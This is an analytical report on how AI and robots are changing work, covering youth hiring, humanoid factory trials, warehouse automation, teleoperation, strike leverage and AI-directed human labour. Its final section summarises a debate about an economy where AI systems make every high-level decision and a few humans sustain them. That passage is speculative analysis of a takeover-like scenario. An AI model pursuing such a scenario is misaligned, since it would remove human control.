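Research from other countries only partly agrees. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. In October 2026, the Banque de France compared occupations by their exposure to AI. It found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak labour market is at least part of the cause.

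None of the three national studies found a large fall in total employment. They conflict over whether AI explains young people's poor job prospects. The American and French comparisons suggest that it plays some part, but neither rules out other differences between exposed occupations and the rest as the cause. A stronger test would compare similar firms that did and did not adopt AI. Even that is difficult, because firms that adopt AI may already have different hiring plans.

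Announced layoffs are a poor substitute for such a test, since companies choose which reason to give. The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 job cuts that American companies have attributed to AI since May 2023, or about 5,000 a month. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) puts the October 2026 figure at only about 1,200. Goldman still sees damage in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank expects firms to keep hiring and firing little for another year. Sceptics quoted there think bosses often keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output.

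### Which humanoids are doing paid work?

Robot statistics need a similar distinction, because companies publicise several different numbers. A production start such as Tesla's, or an output total from a Chinese maker such as Unitree, AgiBot or UBTech, concerns robots made, some of which may still be in a warehouse. Robots that have been sold may go to universities, where researchers use them to develop software, or to customers who want them for display. A robot counts as physical automation only if it does work that a person would otherwise have been paid to do, and no person is steering it.

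Plans are even weaker evidence. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to add up to 1,000 humanoid robots over four years, an average of at most 250 a year.

One of the longest trials took place at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Sacra, an investment research site, reports that Figure's robot, Figure 02, loaded more than 90,000 parts there over 11 months. The robot worked ten-hour shifts and ran for over 1,250 hours in all, loading roughly one part every 50 seconds. A person working 40 hours a week would work about as many hours in seven months, so the trial is better evidence that the robot can keep doing a single task than that robots can replace workers on a large scale.

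Homes are much less predictable than a loading station. Figure's newer Helix 2.5 robots succeeded at only 56 per cent of chores in unfamiliar homes, even after training on recordings of people.

### What 90 per cent success means on a production line

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, has given unusually specific figures for humanoid robots doing a factory job. In a trial announced in March 2026, the robots fitted self-tapping nuts, which cut their own thread, to car parts. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that a robot took nuts from an automatic feeder and placed them in a fixture, and the assembly station then tightened them. The robot had to line up the grooves inside each nut despite small differences in its grip and the pull of a magnetic pin. It succeeded 90.2 per cent of the time over three hours and kept to the line's pace of one cycle every 76 seconds.

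Three hours is enough for about 142 cycles. If each cycle counts as one attempt, the 9.8 per cent failure rate means about 14 failures, or one about every 13 minutes.

The meaning of the 90.2 per cent success rate depends on how Xiaomi counted attempts. ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026) gives the rate for fitting nuts on both sides at once, which suggests that a cycle counted as a success only if both nuts went in. If Xiaomi instead counted each nut separately, there were 284 attempts and 28 failures. Assuming that the failures were unrelated, both nuts would have gone in correctly in only about 81 per cent of cycles (0.902 × 0.902).

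By July Xiaomi had raised the success rate at this station to 98 per cent, one percentage point below its human workers, according to TechNode (2026). The company also gave the robots two new jobs, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding parts bins, and they succeeded 90 per cent of the time at each. But as Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out, Xiaomi didn't say how fast the robot was now working, how many parts it handled or how much of the time it ran without help. The comparison below assumes that the 76-second cycle still applied and that failures were independent of one another, so the chance of n cycles in a row without a failure is the success rate to the power n.

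| Success rate per cycle | Failures in three hours | Average time between failures | Chance of an hour without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.2% (robot, March) | 14 | 13 minutes | under 1% |
| 98% (robot, July) | 3 | 63 minutes | 39% |
| 99% (human workers) | 1 or 2 | 127 minutes | 62% |

At any of these rates, somebody has to stay close by. A misplaced nut may jam the fixture or leave a faulty part to move on to the next station, and on a line that moves every 76 seconds even a two-minute repair holds up other work. The robot would need a success rate of about 99.97 per cent, or one failure in roughly 3,600 cycles, to have a 90 per cent chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without a failure.

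Human workers don't reach that rate either. Factories can still let them work with little supervision because a person who drops a nut usually notices and picks up another. A robot that could detect and correct its own mistakes would need much less supervision, even if it made as many of them. Xiaomi's published rates don't show whether its robots can do this. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) reports that the trial was supervised and that the company called it an "internship".

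One helper could look after several robots. If each failure takes two minutes to clear, a robot at the March rate would need 28 minutes of help every three hours, so one person could in principle look after six. At the July rate it would need under six minutes, and one person could look after about thirty. The real numbers would be lower, because robots will sometimes fail at the same time and have to wait for help. Still, raising the success rate from 90 to 98 per cent would save far more labour than the eight-point difference suggests.

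### Why offices can use less reliable machines

Xiaomi's humanoid succeeded more often than OpenAI's agents, but its task was shorter and more repetitive. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time at repeating one short movement, at a station engineers had prepared. The agents finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, and they faced a different problem each time. A two-hour job made up of 76-second steps would have about 95 of them, and a machine with a 98 per cent chance of completing each step would finish the job without an error only about 15 per cent of the time.

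Failures are also easier to recover from in an office. A researcher can throw away bad code, run several agents at once and check the results later. A robot that drops a casserole has wasted the food, and making a second attempt in parallel requires a second robot. This helps to explain why offices can widely use AI that often fails, while factories keep humanoids in trials even at success rates higher than most users of office AI get. The advantage is smaller where an office mistake is hard to reverse, such as when an agency wrongly stops somebody's benefits.

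The first half of the prediction is therefore right so far, since AI has spread through offices before general manual work. This comparison is about general-purpose robots, because specialised machinery took over much repetitive factory work long ago. But office automation is still well short of taking away administrators' leverage, as the prediction requires. AI does many of their tasks, but nearly all of them still have jobs, and the clearest losses are among young people whom employers never hired. The spread of AI has also increased demand for manual workers. Companies have blamed AI for 208,000 job cuts, while Lichtenberg reports Goldman's estimate of 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres.

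## How can factories and warehouses run almost without people?

Factories are still testing humanoid robots, but they have used simpler industrial robots for decades. These are programmable machines, typically arms, that move in at least three directions. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that 5 million of them were operating in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, while Unitree shipped a little over 5,000 humanoids.

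The International Federation of Robotics expects yearly installations of industrial robots to reach 806,000 in 2029. It counts robots used outside manufacturing separately, and reports that companies bought almost 250,000 of those for professional use in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

### Taking dexterity out of the job

A person can pick a bolt out of a tray whichever way it lies. A conventional robot arm repeats a programmed movement and misses if the bolt is a centimetre out of place. Engineers have mostly dealt with this by changing the job so that it needs less skill:

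| What a worker does by hand | What an automated site does instead |
|---|---|
| Finds a part and turns it the right way round | A fixture holds every part in the same position |
| Grips a drill or a welding torch | The tool is bolted to the end of the arm |
| Starts a screw by feel | A screwdriving machine measures the twisting force, which reveals a crossed thread |
| Peels and sticks a rubber seal | A robot squeezes out a line of sealant |
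| Walks to a shelf to fetch an item | A vehicle brings the shelf to a fixed station |

The sealant works because the designer changed the product as well as the machine. Locating pins are a similar change for assembly. They guide two parts into line, so nobody has to feel for the fit. Such changes don't always remove the worker. Binder notes that a person typically still feeds and positions the work at specialised screwdriving or taping machines. But this takes much less skill than the original task, and a crude gripper may be able to do it.

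### A robot part in FANUC's factory

A lights-out factory is a plant whose routine production runs with nobody on the floor. The Japanese company FANUC comes close to this when it makes parts for the industrial robots it sells. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes how a part moves through a plant of about 40,000 square metres that opened in 2018:

1. Raw parts arrive jumbled together. A robot picks one out with an electromagnet or a suction gripper, and can change its fingertips to suit the shape.
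2. Driverless vehicles link this stage to 13 groups of machines, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. A camera finds the part's position, and a robot with an adjustable gripper loads it into a fixture for cutting.
3. A large robot holds the cut part and turns it while a small robot removes the rough edges. Workers used to clamp parts into fixtures for this job.
4. Automatic equipment feeds the part to a machine that measures its dimensions.
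5. A conveyor takes it to the factory next door, where FANUC assembles the robots.

The finished robots then travel automatically to a test area, according to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*. The machining groups can run unattended through nights and weekends. This depends heavily on recovering automatically from small errors. For example, if a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again without stopping production.

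People still work at the site. FANUC still finds it difficult to automate visual inspection and checking screws, and it monitors the building's heat and humidity partly to prevent heatstroke among workers. At other FANUC plants, workers and robots assemble heavy parts together. FANUC's descriptions also serve as advertisements for its robots. A plant that can run unattended for a weekend may still need a full crew on weekdays.

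Publicity about consumer factories can be imprecise. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* calls the company's plant in Changping, Beijing, fully automated, but also reports that automation covers 81 per cent of the production line and that people supervise and maintain it. Xiaomi promised a phone every second in its marketing, or 31.5 million a year, but the plant makes about 10 million.

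### An order in Amazon's warehouse

A warehouse handles more varied objects than a machining plant, so people do more of the work. According to Human Progress, employees at Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, touch products at only a few stages. They first unpack goods from their shipping boxes into bins, which go into a storage system that can hold more than 30 million items.

After a customer places an order, Amazon says, mobile robots bring the goods to an employee at a workstation, who picks out the right item. For some goods, a robotic arm called Sparrow moves the item from one container to another. A packing machine measures the order and seals it in a paper bag of the right size. Another arm, Robin, puts the package on a small vehicle for sorting, and a third, Cardinal, stacks it in a cart. Proteus, a low robot that can steer around people, moves the cart to the loading dock.

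Robin works despite frequent errors. In research by Amazon's robotics team, a machine-learning model succeeded at 93.73 per cent of grasps and the best conventional method at 92.28 per cent, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). The model still failed about once in every 16 attempts. These failures matter less when a parcel that slips from the suction cups is still on the conveyor, where the robot can try again.

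The parcel next goes to a delivery station, where much more of the work is manual. According to GeekWire, workers often sort parcels by hand, load them into bags and set them out for drivers. A leaked plan called Project Tetromino proposed automating these stations, starting with a $103 million pilot in 2028. EcomCrew's *Amazon Wants Robots to Replace Your Delivery Driver* reports that Amazon said the figures and timetable no longer reflect its plans. Even if the stations were automated, someone would still have to take the parcel to the door.

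Amazon now has over 1 million robots and about 1.5 million workers, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*. Most of the robots carry shelves to employees, who walk less but still pick the items, so the totals are a poor measure of how many people the robots have replaced. Robotic arms are a more direct substitute for human hands, and Amazon plans to more than double its number of arms this year. Its newest arm, Vulcan, combines cameras with force sensors that register contact. Amazon began using Vulcan at two sites in 2025 and expects to use it more widely in 2027.

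### The cost of setting up a robot

If robots can do so much without human-like hands, the number of factories that still employ assemblers needs explaining. Much of the answer is integration, the work of fitting a robot to a particular job. Engineers have to design the fixtures and grippers, program the movements, make the area safe and test the result. Binder puts this at several times the price of the arm itself, and a factory has to repeat much of it when the product changes. The cost of each part is therefore roughly:

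cost per part = (robot + integration) ÷ parts made before the next redesign

Suppose that a robot costs $50,000 and a worker costs $1 per part. These figures are invented, and they leave out electricity and repairs.

| Parts made before redesign | Cost per part with $150,000 of integration | Cost per part with $30,000 of integration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20.00 | $8.00 |
| 100,000 | $2.00 | $0.80 |
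| 1,000,000 | $0.20 | $0.08 |

For the robot to be cheaper than the worker, the factory must make more than 200,000 identical parts if integration is expensive, or more than 80,000 if it is cheap. High volume also makes phones suited to heavy automation. Xiaomi's plant cost 2.4 billion yuan ($343 million), according to *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026). Spread over five years at 10 million phones a year, that is under $7 a phone, but at 100,000 phones a year it would be nearly $690.

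Product variety makes automation harder even when a company can afford the equipment. Siemens, an engineering company that sells factory software, says lights-out production is easy to set up for one standard product on a fixed schedule and harder for anything more varied. FANUC has spent more than two decades refining the automated production of a single kind of product, the metal cabinets that house its robot controllers. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* recounts that the company's first attempt, in 2000, handled parts inefficiently and had many short stoppages. A second building in 2011 had a new layout, storage between stages and better cameras. Since 2022 FANUC has been renewing the first building so that it can run for long hours with "minimal staff".

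Tesla tried to automate much faster. In April 2018, with production of its Model 3 car far behind schedule, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that excessive automation had been a mistake. He later told investors about a robot meant to lay a fibreglass mat on the battery pack. It often failed to pick up the soft material and held up the production line. Tesla then tested the car without the mat and found no difference in noise, so the engineers' first mistake had been to automate a step that the car didn't need. Tesla removed both the mat and the robot.

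Amazon also withdrew a system after announcing it. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several robotic arms. By February 2026 Amazon had stopped using it in its operations, though it kept the underlying technology. Amazon's notice gave no reason, so Blue Jay is weaker evidence of over-automation than Tesla's mat.

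Much of integration is office work, such as design, programming and planning. Binder expects an AI with human-level reasoning to do most of it, and to handle the exceptions that now stop a robot. If so, progress in cognitive automation would make physical automation cheaper even if robot hands didn't improve, and the gap between the two would be shorter than one would expect from comparing AI's reasoning with robots' dexterity. The robotics federation reports that easier programming and integration are already opening automation to new customers, but it doesn't quantify the saving.

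### How much industrial work needs hands?

In July 2026, Binder, a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimated that about a third of heavy industry's tasks need hands. Binder began with an imaginary economy devoted to building more robots, chips and factories, and used American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate which industries it would need. Construction, machinery and electrical equipment dominate this economy, while restaurants and schools almost disappear.

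Binder then looked up the occupations in those industries in O*NET, a US government database that breaks each job into detailed activities. Each activity went into one of five categories according to what a machine would need in order to do it, and Binder weighted the activities by the number of people who perform them. For manual work, Binder also divided the occupations into factory, field and maintenance jobs. Combining the two sets of figures gives:

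| Kind of work | Share of labour in the imaginary economy |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible from a computer | More than 50% |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% |
| Perception, such as reading gauges and measuring parts | 8% |
| Manual work in factory jobs | About 16% |
| Manual work in field jobs, mostly outdoors | About 11% |
| Manual work in maintenance and repair jobs | About 6% |

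The first row is large because industry employs many people to collect data, fill in forms and coordinate others. A steelworks needs a lot of office work, so cognitive automation can do a good deal of the work in physical production. Some machine operation is already being automated too. Driverless trucks increasingly carry ore in mines, and some building sites have driverless excavators.

One weakness of the method is that putting each activity in a single category hides the mix of skills within it. Gao and Huang (2026) split 1,961 O*NET activities into 15,817 smaller actions, about eight per activity, and found that these actions differ sharply in how suitable they are for automation. On their index, physical work with tools averaged 0.054 and planning and design 0.499. "Inspect equipment" might count as perception in Binder's scheme, although the inspector first has to unscrew a panel.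 "Repair equipment" might count as manual, although a mechanic can spend much of the job working out what is wrong. The first error would make industry look easier to automate and the second harder, so it isn't clear which way the total is biased.

Weighting by the number of workers also doesn't account for how long they spend on each activity, so a task that every electrician does for five minutes a week could count as much as one that takes up most of their day.

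Binder puts the share of manual work that machines can't do at only a few per cent, so the 33 per cent is not a measure of that share. The other 67 per cent also doesn't measure how much a factory could produce without people, because a plant that automates everything except one essential repair will still stop when that repair is due.

### Cables, breakdowns and building sites

Wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that connect the electrical parts of a car or machine, are still made largely by hand. Machines can cut, strip, join and tape the wires, but none can lay out a whole harness. The cables bend unpredictably, almost every model of car needs a different arrangement, and low-paid workers have cost less than the machines engineers have tried.

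Maintenance lacks the repetition that makes factory automation profitable. A technician has to reach the fault, work out what has happened, and fix it in whatever space the designer left. In the worst cases, such as a connector behind a flange or a loose fastener inside a cabinet, the technician can't see the part and has to work by feel. Installing equipment is similarly difficult because every building is slightly different.

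Binder suggests moving delicate work into factories. A builder can order a power room that a factory has already assembled and tested. A repairer can replace a whole failed module and have it fixed at a bench elsewhere, as aircraft maintenance crews and data centres already do. Designers of new equipment can put cables and connectors where a machine can reach them.

These methods are most useful for equipment that nobody has built yet. Houses, water mains and older factories will need repairs for decades, and hiring a plumber may cost less than rebuilding a wall for a robot. Mud, weather and uneven ground also make field work harder to automate. Binder thinks the remaining work on industrial building sites is coarse enough for machines, because the pieces are large and equipment already supplies the force. But Binder hasn't tested this claim task by task, and much of that work needs tougher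 robot arms than exist today.

Machines also do some maintenance. At FANUC's motor-parts plant, equipment automatically changes the jaws that hold metal in a lathe and supplies the cutting fluid, according to FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*. Routine servicing is much easier to plan for than an unexpected breakdown because, like production, it happens in the same place and in the same way each time.

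### Fewer workers who are harder to replace

Amazon aims to automate about 75 per cent of its operations by around 2033, according to a Robotics and Automation News report on internal documents that the New York Times obtained in 2025. Amazon would then avoid hiring more than 600,000 people in the United States, including about 160,000 by 2027. Gizmodo reports that Amazon's Shreveport warehouse employs roughly 25 per cent fewer people than it would without automation, and that Amazon plans to copy the design at about 40 sites.

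Amazon also plans to convert an existing warehouse at Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, which had roughly 4,000 workers. *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots* gives an internal projection that the converted site would handle 10 per cent more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people. A cut of 1,200 would mean about 57 per cent more items per worker (1.1 ÷ 0.7).

These are plans to avoid hiring, which, as Fortune (2025) points out, is different from dismissing people. Amazon replied that the documents reflected one team's view and not its overall hiring strategy. Yet in October 2026 it planned to take on more than 300,000 people for the holidays, 20 per cent more than a year earlier (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires*). The two sets of figures are compatible, because seasonal hiring can rise with the number of parcels even while each parcel needs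 less labour. Total hours of work per parcel, including those of temporary staff and contractors, would better show whether automation is reducing the need for labour.

The remaining jobs are changing. Stenlund (2026) reports in *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* that more of the work at a warehouse in Tracy, California, now involves monitoring, maintenance and fixing faults. Amazon expects its most advanced sites to need 30 per cent more staff in reliability, maintenance and engineering. Some of the new work does not take years to learn. Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon robots continuously get smarter* describes a technician in Kent, Washington, whose job is to keep the floor clear so the robots can keep moving.

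How much leverage a maintenance crew has depends on how quickly production suffers when it stops work. Imagine a plant with 100 machines, each of which breaks down at random about once every 1,000 hours and then needs a person to repair it. If all the machines form a single line with no stored parts between them, the first breakdown stops the whole plant, on average after ten hours. If each machine works independently, the share still running after t hours without repairs is:

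share running = e^(−t ÷ 1,000)

About 85 per cent would be running after a week and 51 per cent after four weeks. The owner of the second plant has much longer to find replacements, and could gain more time by keeping spare machines. Dividing machines into separate groups and storing parts, as FANUC does to keep production steady, would also weaken a strike.

Technicians who know a particular plant can still be very hard to replace. Amazon's skilled maintenance jobs often require certificates, and it runs apprenticeships to train people for them. Stone Mountain's other workers may become easier to replace, because the converted warehouse is expected to rely more on temporary employees, according to the documents. A picker who walks out would hold up more parcels than before, but Amazon might need only days to find another.

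## Can remote operators, or workers directed by AI, fill the gap?

Until robots can do varied manual work alone, people and machines can share it in two ways. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely, supplying the judgement it lacks. In AI-directed human labour, an AI system decides what to do and how, and a person does the physical task. Both could spread before general-purpose robots do, and would change which workers are hard to replace.

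### Steering a machine or answering its questions

An operator can have continuous control of a machine, steering every movement it makes. This needs one person per working robot, so it saves little or no labour. It does let the operator work from somewhere safer or cheaper, which is partly why armies use it for weapons. Alternatively, the machine can work alone and call a person when it gets stuck, so one person can look after many machines. Rio Tinto's staff in Perth, for instance, supervise driverless trucks and trains at iron-ore mines about 1,500 kilometres away.

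Delay is a bigger problem for continuous control. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical one-way delay between the company's driverless taxis and its remote staff at about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Somebody steering from abroad would see the road a quarter of a second late, and each command would take another quarter of a second to arrive. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about seven metres in that half second, not counting the operator's reaction time.

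*Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven American driverless-vehicle companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars, but at no more than 10 miles an hour. Waymo's staff mostly give advice, such as confirming that a junction is clear, while the car's software does the driving and can reject the advice. If they are slow to answer, the car waits. Wrong advice can still do harm. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

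Delay also makes it harder to handle objects by sight alone. With a total delay of half a second, a gripper would keep crushing a paper cup for that long after the cup began to buckle. Software on the robot can limit the gripper's force, leaving the operator to choose what to pick up and where to put it.

Each rescue by a remote operator also produces training data. The recording shows the situation in which the robot failed and the movements that solved the problem, so it covers the cases the robot's model handles worst.

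### Shop shelves, taxis and housework

The Tokyo company Telexistence has put shelf-stocking robots in the back rooms of more than 300 Japanese convenience stores since 2022. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* quotes a report that about 60 people in Manila monitor and control the robots around the clock. When a robot drops a can, an operator may put on a virtual-reality headset and use joysticks to recover it. Slashdot's summary of the same report, under the same title, adds that operators step in about 4 per cent of the time and earn between $250 and $315 a month.

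Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 full-time employees (168 hours a week ÷ 40). If the 60 are the whole workforce, about 14 are on duty at once, each covering about 21 stores. Aruco reports that one operator can supervise up to about 50 robots.

Those ratios may exaggerate how much labour the robots save. According to an older article in The Robot Report, each robot at one store could replace one to three hours of human work a day. At that rate, 300 robots would replace 2,100 to 6,300 hours a week, while 60 operators on a 40-hour week would work 2,400. At the low end, the robots would save no labour. Telexistence could still profit, because the operators' pay amounts to only $50 to $63 per store each month. Much of the benefit may therefore come from moving the work to a country with lower wages, which also fits Japan's reluctance to expand immigration.

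Waymo's remote staff save far more labour. In February 2026 about 70 were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars gave more than 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, human drivers would need 200,000 hours to cover the same distance, 17 times as many. The comparison leaves out the mechanics, cleaners and others who keep the cars on the road.

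None of the seven companies would tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their vehicles need help. With Waymo's staffing in February, no more than 2.3 per cent of its fleet could get help at once if each agent helped one car at a time. The fleet has since grown to about 4,000 cars (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), and the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of agents to cars, a fleet of that size would need about 467 agents on duty.

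Home robots are much closer to being continuously controlled by remote operators. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that 1X's humanoid NEO was on sale for $20,000 in October, but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. 1X offers this for chores that NEO can't yet do alone. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains that the owner lists the harder tasks and schedules an "Expert Mode" session. Even with an operator, NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch.

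If 10,000 owners each booked three hours a week, 1X would need 750 full-time operators. The Robot Report has suggested that 1X sell NEO as a robot for remote workers to operate in homes, hotels and care for the elderly. 1X instead wants to make NEO autonomous, using recordings of the chores. Bernt Børnich, its founder, says in Ynetnews' *NEO* that the company can't improve the product without customers' data. Owners can set the hours when operators may take control and block their access to rooms such as bedrooms.

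### How many operators do 100 robots need?

Suppose that each of 100 robots needs help 10 per cent of the time, and that one robot's trouble has nothing to do with another's. On average, ten operators are busy. But if only ten were on duty, more than ten robots would need help about 42 per cent of the time, and some would have to wait. A rule of thumb for having enough operators at about 98 per cent of moments is:

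operators needed ≈ Np + 2√(Np(1 − p))

Here N is the number of robots and p is the share of the time each one needs help.

| Robots | Share of time each needs help | Operators busy on average | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 16 |
| 100 | 4% | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 119 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 17 |

A larger fleet needs fewer operators per robot, because random peaks in the need for help in one part of the fleet tend to coincide with quiet spells in another. Better software makes a bigger difference. If it cuts the share of time each robot needs help from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, 100 robots can manage with three operators instead of 16.

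The calculation fails when many robots need help at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion, and the company paused its service. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, observed that robotaxis were blocking one another. Staff might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car separately.

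If a shared problem raised the proportion of robots needing help from 1 per cent to 30 per cent, three operators overseeing 100 robots would face about 30 stranded ones. A company can keep spare operators for such days or change the software so that its robots need help less often. Waymo chose to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out.

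### Could operators strike?

A few remote operators can quickly halt many robots by stopping work. If each robot gets stuck at random about once an hour and nobody frees it, half the fleet will stop within 42 minutes. The loss may still be small. In a Tokyo convenience store, for example, an employee could spend one to three hours stocking the shelves by hand.

Operators may also be easy to replace. *Robot Operator*, a job advertisement from Astro Robotics, which employs Telexistence's operators, describes the job as a way into a career in technology, which suggests that newcomers can learn it. An employer could also move the work to any city with a fast enough connection. Waymo has four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, so if one went on strike, staff at the other three could still answer requests. About half of its remote staff work abroad and might not join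 a strike called in America.

Waymo's Event Response Team probably has more leverage than the company's other remote staff. The team works only in the United States, deals with crashes and emergency services, and is certified for these more complex tasks. It is also the only group that can move a stopped car remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). If its members refused to work, Waymo could have trouble keeping any cars on public roads.

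Most operators would have to use their leverage early, because the software that could replace them learns from their work. Slashdot reports that the workers in Manila are training AI systems meant to eliminate human operators entirely. If those systems cut the need for help from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, the company could manage 100 robots with three operators instead of eight.

Factory workers are better placed to organise than remote operators, because they share a site and often a union. Workers at Hyundai, the South Korean carmaker, voted 92 per cent in favour of authorising a strike in June and demanded a veto over new robots (Stan, 2026, *Hyundai robot strike*). Telexistence's operators work for a contractor in a different country from the stores, and may never meet the shop staff whose support would make a strike more effective.

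### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

An AI that plans well but handles objects badly could also direct human workers. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe manual workers who wear phones with cameras and microphones. AI would monitor each worker and give specific advice in real time. It could also use the recordings to improve whole factories, and could adjust a large project's plans as work progressed.

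Using AI to direct human workers requires better AI but not better robots, so Davidson and Hadshar expect it to come before fully automated factories. In what they call a rough research note, they estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold. The last column below shows how the total changes if each gain is only 50 per cent, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Source of the gain | Forethought's estimate | What it rests on | If each gain is 50% |
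|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | 1.5× |
| Better-run organisations | 3× | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average | 1.5× |
| More manual workers | 2× | Office workers switch to manual work | 1.5× |
| All three multiplied | 12×, rounded to about 10× | | 3.4× |

The figure for individual workers is based on the assumption that advice can bring average workers up to the level of the best. Whether it can depends on why the best workers are better. A fast bricklayer may know a more efficient order of steps, which AI could pass on through an earpiece, but may also be stronger or have steadier hands. On a production line that runs at a fixed speed, a faster worker may spend the time saved waiting. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that AI could take people beyond today's best, in which case the estimate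 of a doubling would be too low.

Better organisation contributes most to the total, but it is harder to credit to AI. A top firm may lead because it has newer machines or a more valuable product, which good planning can't supply immediately. It may also employ the best workers, in which case multiplying the two factors would count some of the same gain twice.

The extra workers are a one-time addition of labour and would not raise output per person. Doubling output this way would require twice as many manual workers and enough equipment for all of them. Twice as many builders with the same number of cranes would probably put up less than twice as many buildings. A tenfold rise in output would also need far more steel, electricity and other inputs, although the same methods could help to produce those.

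A tenfold rise is therefore closer to an upper estimate than a forecast, unless AI raises people's performance well above today's best. But even the 3.4-fold rise would be enormous, and would need no breakthrough in dexterity. AI could fill a good part of the gap by directing workers, if people were willing to be directed.

### The cameras in Delhi's garment factories

Two garment factories in Delhi's industrial belt tried a crude version of such monitoring in the spring of 2026. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) describes the trial, drawing on interviews with 20 of the factories' workers. A startup called Egolab supplied cameras that tailors and helpers wore on their heads, to collect footage of skilled hands for training robots. In exchange, it offered factory owners free reports on their workers' productivity. A sample report attributed 51 per cent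 of idle time to socialising and showed productivity falling by 35 per cent after lunch.

Egolab's sales material described the cameras as voluntary, but the workers said supervisors kept telling them to put the cameras back on and wouldn't explain the purpose. At one factory, a tailor and his friends opened the cameras, played the memory cards on their phones and found that the cameras were recording their voices as well as their hands. Others repeatedly took the cameras off to spoil the footage. A manager said no worker wore the camera for a full eight-hour shift.

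Both factories dropped the experiment after two weeks. The refusals probably contributed, but strikes over pay were spreading through the area then, and neither company has explained its decision. The case is better evidence that monitoring depends on workers' cooperation than that workers can stop companies from collecting such data. The article cites a projection that robotics laboratories will spend over $1.5 billion on 100 million to one billion hours of footage in three years, or roughly $1.50 to $15 an hour. A buyer on that scale can go to another factory, but a wider refusal would be harder to get round. India's oldest trade union has publicly objected to using workers to build automation tools, according to Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026).

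### Thousands of people or tens of millions?

AI could eventually do more than advise factory workers. In their debate, Cotra and Lee consider an economy in which AI makes all the high-level decisions and people with cameras on their heads follow instructions through earpieces. Cotra asks whether a thousand people doing unskilled physical work might be enough to sustain a population of AI systems. Lee agrees that such an economy could exist well before robots can do everything people do, but thinks it would take tens of millions of people.

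Cotra is imagining millions of robots, with thousands of people doing the odd jobs left over. Lee still thinks thousands of people would be far too few, because those jobs are scattered across the world. Somebody has to climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. A robot might do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, but a person has to be there to do the rest.

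Lee and Cotra disagree partly about how large an economy the AI systems would need. Lee is describing something close to today's economy, with its huge range of products, while Cotra is asking only what would keep the AI systems running and growing. If an economy has enough physical work for a billion people and robots do 99 per cent of it, the rest still takes ten million people. If there is only enough work for five million, the rest takes 50,000 people, or 5,000 if robots do 99.9 per cent.

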